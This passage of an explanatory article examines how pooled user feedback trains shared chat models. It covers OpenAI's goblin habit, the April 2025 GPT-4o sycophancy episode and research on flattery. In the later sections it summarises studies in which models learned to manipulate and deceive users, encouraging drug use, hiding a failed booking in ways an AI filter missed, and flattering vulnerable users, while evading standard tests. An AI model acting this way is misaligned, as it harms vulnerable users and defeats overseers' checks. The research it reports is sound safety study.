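Other experiments suggest that a prompt can hide a habit without removing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that when researchers train a model on bad examples under a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, the behaviour rarely appears under ordinary prompts. But models that had learned from insecure code under a prompt calling them malicious and evil could still misbehave when a new prompt resembled the old one. Even "You write secure code" could bring the behaviour back. A related method trains models to associate bad behaviour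 with an invented word, but *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) calls the boundary "leaky" because the behaviour also appears without the word. Retiring a personality therefore removes one prompt that evokes a habit, but the weights may still produce it in conversations that sound similar, as OpenAI suggests when it jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy".

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to hold a habit in place. During fine-tuning they add a penalty to the loss:

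total loss = loss on the new examples + distance from the original model under the default prompt

The distance compares the probabilities that the new model and a frozen copy of the original give to each next word. It is zero if the probabilities match and grows as they diverge. The model can therefore learn the habit under the training prompt, but training penalizes changes to its ordinary answers.

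| Model | Penalty | Goblin mentions under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

This might have suited OpenAI, which wanted playfulness only in the Nerdy setting. It is much less useful for an ordinary pooled update, because the company collects those ratings to change the default answers. The researchers also tested only fixed system prompts, so their results don't show whether habits spread in the same way from one topic of conversation to another.

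### Filtering out the words

OpenAI's filter for creature words deals with reused answers, but it can remove only the words that someone has thought to look for. OpenAI started with goblins and gremlins and found the raccoons and pigeons later. The same problem could arise with any reward learned from preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model that, after training on such a reward alone, put the word "galactic" into almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt. A check for "galactic" alone would have missed a second habit. The model also increasingly named the online forum the prompts came from in the reasoning it writes before an answer, and the share of reasoning that did so grew from 1% to 59%.

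There is also some evidence that a habit can pass through text that does not express it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether a model trained on another model's paraphrases picks up that model's fondness for an animal. Preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18 points when they contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering out related content appears insufficient to prevent this.

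*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found this hidden transfer much more fragile. The researchers told one model to love an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. When the second model had its default system prompt in both training and testing, it mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, it did so in up to 98%. With no system prompt in testing, the figure was about 13% at most in either case. The effect also vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Public evidence does not settle whether hidden transfer matters in a commercial model, but the goblins in OpenAI's case did not need it to spread, because they appeared openly in the data and a search could find them.

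### Does scale protect everyone else?

A pooled update weights each user only by their share of the ratings, so a company with millions of users has some reason to hope that no individual will have much influence. Companies also filter feedback, combine it with other reward signals and test each new model before releasing it.

Yet a user who supplies a tiny share of all ratings can have a large influence on one subject. Suppose a company has a million ratings, of which 500 concern baking, and one baker supplied 200 of those. She accounts for 0.02% of all ratings but 40% of the feedback the model learns from on baking. If she rewards long anecdotes before the recipe, few other ratings will counteract her preference. Whether the anecdotes then spread to answers about plumbing depends on how well the model keeps the two subjects apart, which nobody has measured in a commercial assistant. Similarly,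 little discouraged the goblins, since OpenAI describes no other reward that penalised them and a single goblin in an answer could seem charming.

Researchers at MIT found that feedback from a single ordinary account can change what small open models tell everyone, even when it is mixed with much more feedback from other people. This undercuts the assumption that one person's influence must shrink to nothing as ratings accumulate. It does not show that one person has changed ChatGPT, since large commercial models may be harder to influence and companies have safeguards that such experiments leave out.

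Dilution works best on habits that many people rate and disagree about, like the cheerful sign-off once a company limits how much each rater counts. It protects much less against a habit that a few people reward and nobody else rates. Tests can also miss such habits. OpenAI says that the goblins "crept in subtly", and that no failed test or sudden jump in a training measurement pointed to the cause. The company noticed them in November because users complained about the model's manner and one researcher asked about two particular words. It released GPT-5.4 before it traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward.

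## How user approval makes a shared model sycophantic

The goblins came from a reward that OpenAI wrote for one optional setting. User approval can push the default model in a more predictable direction, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025, user approval helped make ChatGPT flatter its users for several days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launching it in ChatGPT. To make a major update, the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

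One of them was a new reward signal built from thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which it does not describe but which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This can happen even if the primary signal stays in place. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 2 points more. If the primary reward has a weight of 90% and the thumbs reward 10%, the frank answer scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

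These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't say how much of the change came from thumbs ratings. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that the chat model easily exploited it. He argues that reinforcement learning raises whichever reward is easiest to raise, which fits Meta's experience, where rewarding hearts led to more goodbyes. Some of Lambert's colleagues in the field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. He disagrees, partly because people who train models at several companies told him they weren't thinking about user retention.

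The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. The A/B test was very unlikely to expose the problem, because a model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to get good thumbs ratings in a test too.

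OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not asked these staff to look for it and had no release test that measured it. It trusted the numbers and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI began the rollback the next day.

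OpenAI then said it would:

- treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and to offer more personalization. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

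### When training raises agreement

A reward can favour agreement on some questions and correction on others, so the episode doesn't show that approval must lead to flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out whether training will strengthen agreement or correction.

They start from a model that can give many answers to the same message, each with some probability. In the ideal case, training on a reward r changes these probabilities so that

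new probability of an answer is proportional to old probability × e^(β × r)

The number β measures how hard the company trains. Real training only approximates this result.

Suppose Ana, the would-be baker, says that she needs no licence to sell bread, and that this is false in her town. Some of the model's possible answers agree with her and the rest correct her. If p is the share that agree before training, then

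change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all

Each M is the average of e^(β × r) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers or all answers. Agreement therefore rises only if M_agree is larger than M_correct. The table applies the formula to invented rewards.

| Rewards | Agreement before training | After light training (β = 0.1) | After heavier training (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
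| Agreeing answers score 1 point higher | 30% | 32% | 54% |
| Agreeing answers score 1 point higher, but the model rarely gives them | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Corrections score 0.5; one agreeing answer in 20 scores 4 and the rest 0 | 30% | 29.5% | 49% |

In the second row, a model that is sure of its facts resists the pressure to agree because it has few agreeing answers for training to make more likely. In the third row, corrections score higher on average, and light training slightly reduces agreement. Heavier training raises it, because the rare high-scoring answers that agree with the user come to dominate. A company could see agreement fall early in training but be higher by the end. A similar condition applies when a company doesn't train the model but has it write several answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

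Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to prefer agreement over correction. If p is now the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the bias is

average of log(p / (1 − p)) over these pairs

When the bias is positive, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score. A majority preference for agreement doesn't always make the bias positive, because strong rejection of a few terrible agreeing answers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of all votes, yet the bias is about −0.09 and the reward favours correction.

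This result is exact only if a single score per answer can reproduce people's choices. Otherwise, it holds only if the bias is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. A reward model can learn to agree both with a user who thinks a policy is wise and with one who thinks it foolish, so the bias does not favour one side of a debate.

The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement rose on the first group of prompts and fell on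 the second, as the theory predicts. The questions all had checkable answers, and the experiment doesn't measure how a reward model trained on thumbs ratings would score answers to a question about someone's marriage.

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

penalty = (1/β) × log(M_agree / M_correct), or 0 if that is negative

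In the table's first row, the penalty is 1 point, equal to the advantage that agreement had. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one provably changes the trained model least. It does not reduce agreement below its starting level, so a model that agreed with Ana 30% of the time would still do so. A company would probably use one penalty for all prompts, because separate penalties take a lot of computation and may not carry over to new prompts. A single penalty would prevent a rise only on average.

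The researchers have not tested their version in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to select among answers. In practice, agreement with a false claim is hard to recognise because users often imply a belief without stating it. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

### Do people choose the flattering answer?

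The theory does not establish how strongly people prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, studied this question in three public collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), paid, trained annotators in five countries chose among four answers, most of which a model had written to reflect different values.

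Bhattacharjee's team graded the answers on its scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, using only conversations in which the user made a claim. The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last two rows give the same calculation for errors.

| Margin, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
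|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More agreeable, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| More agreeable, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

In each collection, the most common result was a tie. Where people did prefer the more agreeable answer, the user was often right, so agreeing was correct. The margin for inappropriate agreement was much smaller, at most 2.3 points. People also tended to reject answers that attacked valid claims, and in Chatbot Arena this margin was about twice as large. So the data doesn't support the idea that people generally reward flattery, and training on their choices could make a harsh model less harsh as well as make a frank one sycophantic.

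Chatbot Arena is the most worrying of the three because its voters are real users judging answers to their own questions, much as people do when they press thumbs up. The moral category covers judgments of right and wrong and of other people, such as a tenant's claim that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. When such claims were invalid, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The margin in Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it shrank. But Arena voters who invited criticism and made an invalid claim preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, so some people reward correction when they have asked for it.

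A small preference for agreement can have a large effect after heavy training. In about a fifth of Chatbot Arena comparisons, only one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, and voters chose that answer 55% of the time. Under the reward model formula, this is a lead of about 0.2 points. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, that lead would raise agreement from 30% to 35% at β = 1 and to more than half at β = 5. These estimates are rough because they treat all prompts alike. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model often rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may learn to agree with everyone.

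The audit also depends on AI graders. Two other graders confirmed that preferred answers were more agreeable on average in all three collections, but any two graders gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement only 71–78% of the time. A 2-point margin is small compared with that disagreement. Some of the narrower categories may also be based on little more than 100 comparisons.

People's choices look different when the options differ more sharply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. This supports the idea that people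 like a flattering companion, although the audit shows that two ordinary answers rarely give them such a clear choice.

Ratings from real use show the same pattern on sensitive subjects. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't their own, or actions they might regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than usual. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already believed, and rarely by making things up. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% in software development. A reward based on thumbs may therefore work reasonably well for code but badly for relationship advice.

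### Replacing the raters with an AI judge

Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results favour feedback from explicit rules or other models, which would avoid the bias of human raters. A second experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how the bias can return through the rules.

The researchers began with a list of 3,602 values and used a model to pick 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, among them empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. Another model wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each set. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average.

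After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from the first group agreeing more and the rest from the second group agreeing less. The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, and was still growing at the end. It appeared for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

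Some of the instructions came close to asking for this behaviour. The ones for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A model wrote these instructions without being asked for sycophancy, and a company that has a model write its instructions might not read them closely. But the researchers had searched for values that would cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others, including "intellectual objectivity" and "clinical precision". The experiment shows that a careless definition of a good answer can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often companies write such definitions or whether a much larger model would respond as strongly.

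### When the same person asks and rates

Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, reasoning that people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. A user who builds a false belief into a question holds that belief, while an independent rater may not.

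Suppose a user's question rests on a misconception that one person in five holds. Raters who hold it prefer the answer that agrees with the user 80% of the time, and other raters prefer that answer 30% of the time. Independent raters then choose agreement in 40% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour correction. If the users who ask such questions rate the answers themselves, they choose agreement in 80% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour agreement. Using independent raters would help much less if people favour agreeable answers because they sound kind, since independent raters might be just as biased.

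The evidence is suggestive but weak. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions and showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no such preference, though they also wrote many of the prompts they judged, including every message after the first in each conversation. They were paid by the hour, had training and often had to explain their choices. Writing the question may matter less than having a personal stake in the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not compare the annotators' own prompts with the ones they were given, which would have been a useful test.

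The question matters in practice for pooled updates, because a thumbs up normally comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Meta has annotators compare replies to sampled user conversations, so the person judging the replies is not the person who wrote the prompt. Annotators cost money, though, and they may not know whether the user's plan is sensible or what the user wanted.

### Flattery in everyone's answers

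Apart from the April GPT-4o update, the measured effects of pooled feedback are moderate. The audit's margins for inappropriate agreement and the gap in the AI-judge experiment are all below 3 points, less than half the 7-point rise that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when they placed a matching user profile directly before the question. OpenAI has given no comparable figure for the April update, but its users plainly found it worse than a change of a few points.

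Models that were never withdrawn can also be sycophantic. The same researchers tested 14 models with messages designed to elicit agreement, without giving them any information about the user beforehand. Claude 4.6 Opus agreed inappropriately in about 0.2% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48%. All 14 come from companies that use people's preferences in some form, so using them doesn't make a high rate inevitable. The test doesn't show how much of the difference comes from feedback rather than other training.

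A pooled update reaches everyone, so the flattery it teaches can be easy to notice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, and many of them got similar flattery and could compare it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had contacted him about it before OpenAI published its first statement. A slower change might attract less attention. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9% of the discussions it studied, while some users welcomed the validation and credited it with improving their lives.

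The amount of sycophancy also varies by user. Averaged over the 14 models, inappropriate agreement occurred in 34% of answers to users who sounded defensive or eager for validation, and in 14% of answers to users who invited criticism.

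## When a shared model learns to treat users differently

If a shared model flatters defensive users more than users who invite criticism, it is already responding to signs of who is writing. Pooled feedback can strengthen this behaviour by training the model to follow a rule of the form "if the user looks like this, answer like that". The harm can then fall almost entirely on a few people.

### When it pays to single people out

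Suppose flattery raises the reward by a with users who want it and lowers it by b with everyone else. Let q be the chance, judging by what is in the model's input, that the current user wants flattery. Flattery then raises the average reward when

q × a > (1 − q) × b, which is the same as q > b / (a + b)

Suppose that a and b are equal, so training favors flattery when q is above 50%, and that 2% of users want flattery. If nothing in the input distinguishes these users from the rest, q is 2% for everybody and training pushes the model to be frank. But suppose that 90% of the users who want flattery ask for reassurance in their messages, as do 1% of other users. Among 10,000 users, 278 ask for reassurance, and 180 of them want flattery, so q is about 65% for that group. Training then pushes the model to flatter all 278, including 98 who would rather have a frank answer, and to stay frank with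 the other 9,722.

A cap on ratings per person would not prevent this, because nobody in the example has to rate often. The model would also apply the rule to people who write in the same way but never rate anything.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, appear to have been the first to demonstrate this effect in a chat model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four settings.

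| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
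| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, updated the model with KTO, and repeated the process with the updated model. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit proposed taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her on how to avoid detection.

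Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers ran therapy talk again with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval, and the rest rewarded good advice. The model received notes about each user, much like a memory profile, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else appropriately.

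The researchers illustrated the difference with a model trained on users of whom 10% were gameable. They wrote two sets of notes about the same man, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine his addiction, the model warned him about relapsing and offered to help him plan the week without the drug.

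The way feedback was selected may help explain why so few users had so much influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as thumbs up, so users who took part in 2% of conversations could in principle have supplied up to 32% of the approved examples. Real feedback could be similarly skewed if people mostly rate answers that strongly please or annoy them.

The model also didn't need notes that called anyone gullible. Williams and colleagues tried several other cues, with half of the users gameable:

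- In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- In another, the model had no notes and only subtle hints in the user's message. It struggled to tell users apart from one message but had no trouble after two turns.
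- When both kinds of user opened with identical text, the model could learn who was gameable only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The 20% matters because people whose feedback never rewarded harm still received it when the model misjudged them.

### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity on their trained models. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to a quiz question, and the other asks for feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

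Part of the explanation is that these tests measure something else. A model can correct a wrong quiz answer and still encourage a gambler. That difference must matter, because training only on gameable users gave the models no incentive to hide their behaviour, and their habits did carry over to topics outside their training. The tests also don't trigger targeted behaviour, because the quiz questions come without the notes about a vulnerable user that set it off.

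An average over real conversations can also hide targeting. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people each have ten chats. One model gives harmful answers in half of the chats of 2% of users and in none of the other users' chats. Another gives harmful answers in 1% of all chats, regardless of the user. Both models have the same average rate of harmful chats, 1%.

| | Harm concentrated on 2% of users | Harm spread over everyone |
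|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats out of 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average rate of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful chats expected in a random sample of 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful answers expected to 1,000 test questions without user cues | 0 | 10 |
| Users with three or more harmful chats | about 189 | about 1 |

A company that monitors the average would rate the two models the same, and a company that relies on the test questions would prefer the one that repeatedly harms 200 people. Either company would see the difference only if it grouped the chats by user. Even then, someone has to recognise the harmful answers, which is difficult when the harm comes from leaving out a risk.

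### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, into each round of training. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a company could have concluded that the safeguard was working.

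They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

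In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to avoid mentioning the error and discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether she really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge rarely rejected these replies, although it could see that the booking had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. A user who was falsely told that her booking had succeeded would eventually discover that she had no ticket, but one who was talked out of the trip might never suspect that the advice was hiding an error.

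### How far the result generalises

These experiments show that targeting can emerge, but they don't measure how often it does. The users were simulated, and their conversations with the model lasted only one or two turns. The booking tool failed every time, and in action advice the harmful choice always led to a pleasant experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unrealistic, and they didn't test real people because of the cost and ethical problems. They tested the 2% case only in therapy talk. When all users were gameable, they found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but even those are small compared with the models behind commercial assistants.

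Williams and colleagues argue that feedback from paid annotators should be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn what pleases annotators in general but not which ones to flatter.

Meta's production data suggests that reward models pick up information about users who rate answers themselves. Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict users' signals relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the quality of the latest reply. This shows a reward responding to the user's mood, but it is not evidence that Meta's chatbot singled anyone out.

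Whether larger models were safer depended on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rebuilt three of the four settings with equal numbers of gameable and other users, and trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. An independent AI judge scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers measured the gap in scores between the two groups of users. In therapy talk, larger models developed smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap). In action advice and political questions, they developed bigger gaps (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72).

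Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the settings. The therapy prompt gave the model a caring role and stated the user's traits. In the other two settings, the model acted as a general assistant and had to infer from the user's style whether the person wanted validation or held fixed political views. Larger models may be better at that inference. Commercial assistants also have to infer most of what they know about a new user, so their size is not much reassurance.

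The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers that the model writes to the same prompt. It can reinforce only what the model already tends to write in that situation, which makes the original safety training more likely to keep working. They also found that most safety tests run before training did not predict which models would become harmful, although in action advice the models that were less sycophantic at the start developed much smaller gaps.

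### When the model cannot tell who wants flattery

If a model can't tell which users want flattery, training might still make it more flattering for everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this with a method for training empathetic chatbots that uses a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. By default, 24.6% of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50%, hid the users' goals from the model, and tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

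Before training, the model, Qwen2.5-7B, told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model also reassured more of the posters who were not at fault. Training had lowered its threshold for reassurance without making it worse at distinguishing the two groups. Reassurance rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not ask, so asking for honesty barely helped.

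A minority of users could shift the model's answers to everyone because feedback from the others did little to counter theirs. The model rarely challenged users during training, so those who would have preferred a challenge had few chances to reward one. This resembles a small b in the formula above. If unwanted reassurance is barely penalized, reassuring users increases expected reward even when q is low.

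When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead reassured validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting. So the same feedback can make a model slightly too lenient with everybody or extremely lenient with a few, depending on what information it has about them.

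It is less clear which cues a model can use to target users. In one run, a meaningless tag marking the type of user did not lead to targeting, though favourite colours did. Zhang and colleagues caution that the model in this run had settled into a different way of earning reward, so the question remains open. Their main results also come from one family of models and one user simulator. But the standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change here either. The Qwen models' scores stayed within about 4 points of the original, while reassurance of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points.

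### Different answers for Democrats and Republicans

A shared model can also learn to tailor its political answers to the user's party. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies separate models that learn from different audiences, but one of its experiments trained a single model on balanced feedback from synthetic Democrats and Republicans. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each synthetic user preferred the answer whose chosen option had the most support in their own party and rejected the one with the least. Every training example identified the user's party.

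The researchers then asked each trained model 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Mistral-7B chose different answers on about 19–24% of them. Its answers to Democrats also leaned 5 to 8 points further towards Democratic opinion than its answers to Republicans, measured by subtracting an option's support among Republicans from its support among Democrats. Qwen2.5-1.5B changed its answer on only 3–4% of questions, with almost no consistent political direction. A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, responded less consistently when the prompt's wording changed.

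Törnberg and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, since they trained each model only once, and the difference between Mistral and Qwen could partly be chance. A model may also respond to party labels before any such training, and the 19–24% rate of differing answers includes any differences that already existed. The experiment does show that balanced feedback need not produce balanced answers. If a company checked Mistral's answers averaged over both parties, the leanings could largely cancel out, even though a Democrat and a Republican asking the same question would sometimes get different answers.

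### Training on a description of the user

Some researchers build this kind of conditional behaviour on purpose, because people want different things from an assistant. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had a language model write a persona for each user from that user's past messages. Each persona listed up to five preferences for how the assistant should respond, which might include using statistics or keeping answers brief.

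In one of their two methods, the model writes 64 answers to a user's request. A reward model reads the persona along with the conversation and gives each answer a score:

r(answer | conversation, persona)

The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair. The method then uses a version of DPO that includes the persona in the model's input. As in KTO, let g be the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Training raises

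log σ(β × (g of the preferred answer − g of the rejected answer))

Because the persona appears in both the reward and the input, the model can learn that an answer is good for one kind of user and bad for another. All of this learning goes into the shared weights. The other method rewrites an answer the user complained about to address the complaint, then trains the model to prefer the rewrite, again with the persona in the input.

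Jin and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They held back conversations from 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 model compare each new answer with the one ChatGPT had originally given. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new answer won, with no persona in the model's input during the test.

| Model | Fit with the persona | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
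| Before training | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Trained with a reward that ignores the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Trained with a persona-based reward | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| Trained on rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |

The persona-based reward improved the fit with users' preferences by 8.3 points compared with the ordinary reward. Its overall advantage was only 3.4 points, so most of the improvement over the original model came from training on a good general reward. Including the persona in the test input added just 1.3 points to the fit. The model may have inferred users' preferences from the conversation or learned preferences that many users share. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, for example, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and only 4.9% a casual one.

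In a small study, ten participants judged 50 answers each and preferred the two trained models to the original 74.0% and 72.6% of the time. Both the quality and the variety of the feedback mattered. When the researchers stopped filtering out poor rewrites, the gain from the method that used them fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Training on 1,268 people who each contributed a little worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

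None of these tests measured whether the models became more sycophantic. The judge was asked which answer better fit the preferences in the user's persona, so a flattering answer would win if the persona described someone who likes flattery. Jin and colleagues did tell the model to follow safety guidelines when it rewrote answers, even if the user suggested otherwise, but agreeing with a shaky business plan doesn't break a safety rule. If Ana's persona included "responds well to encouragement", the reward model could favour replies that praised her forecast of 200 customers a night. Training would then teach the shared model to connect that line with praise, and other users with a similar line in their personas could get undeserved praise for their own plans.

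## Memory and preference profiles

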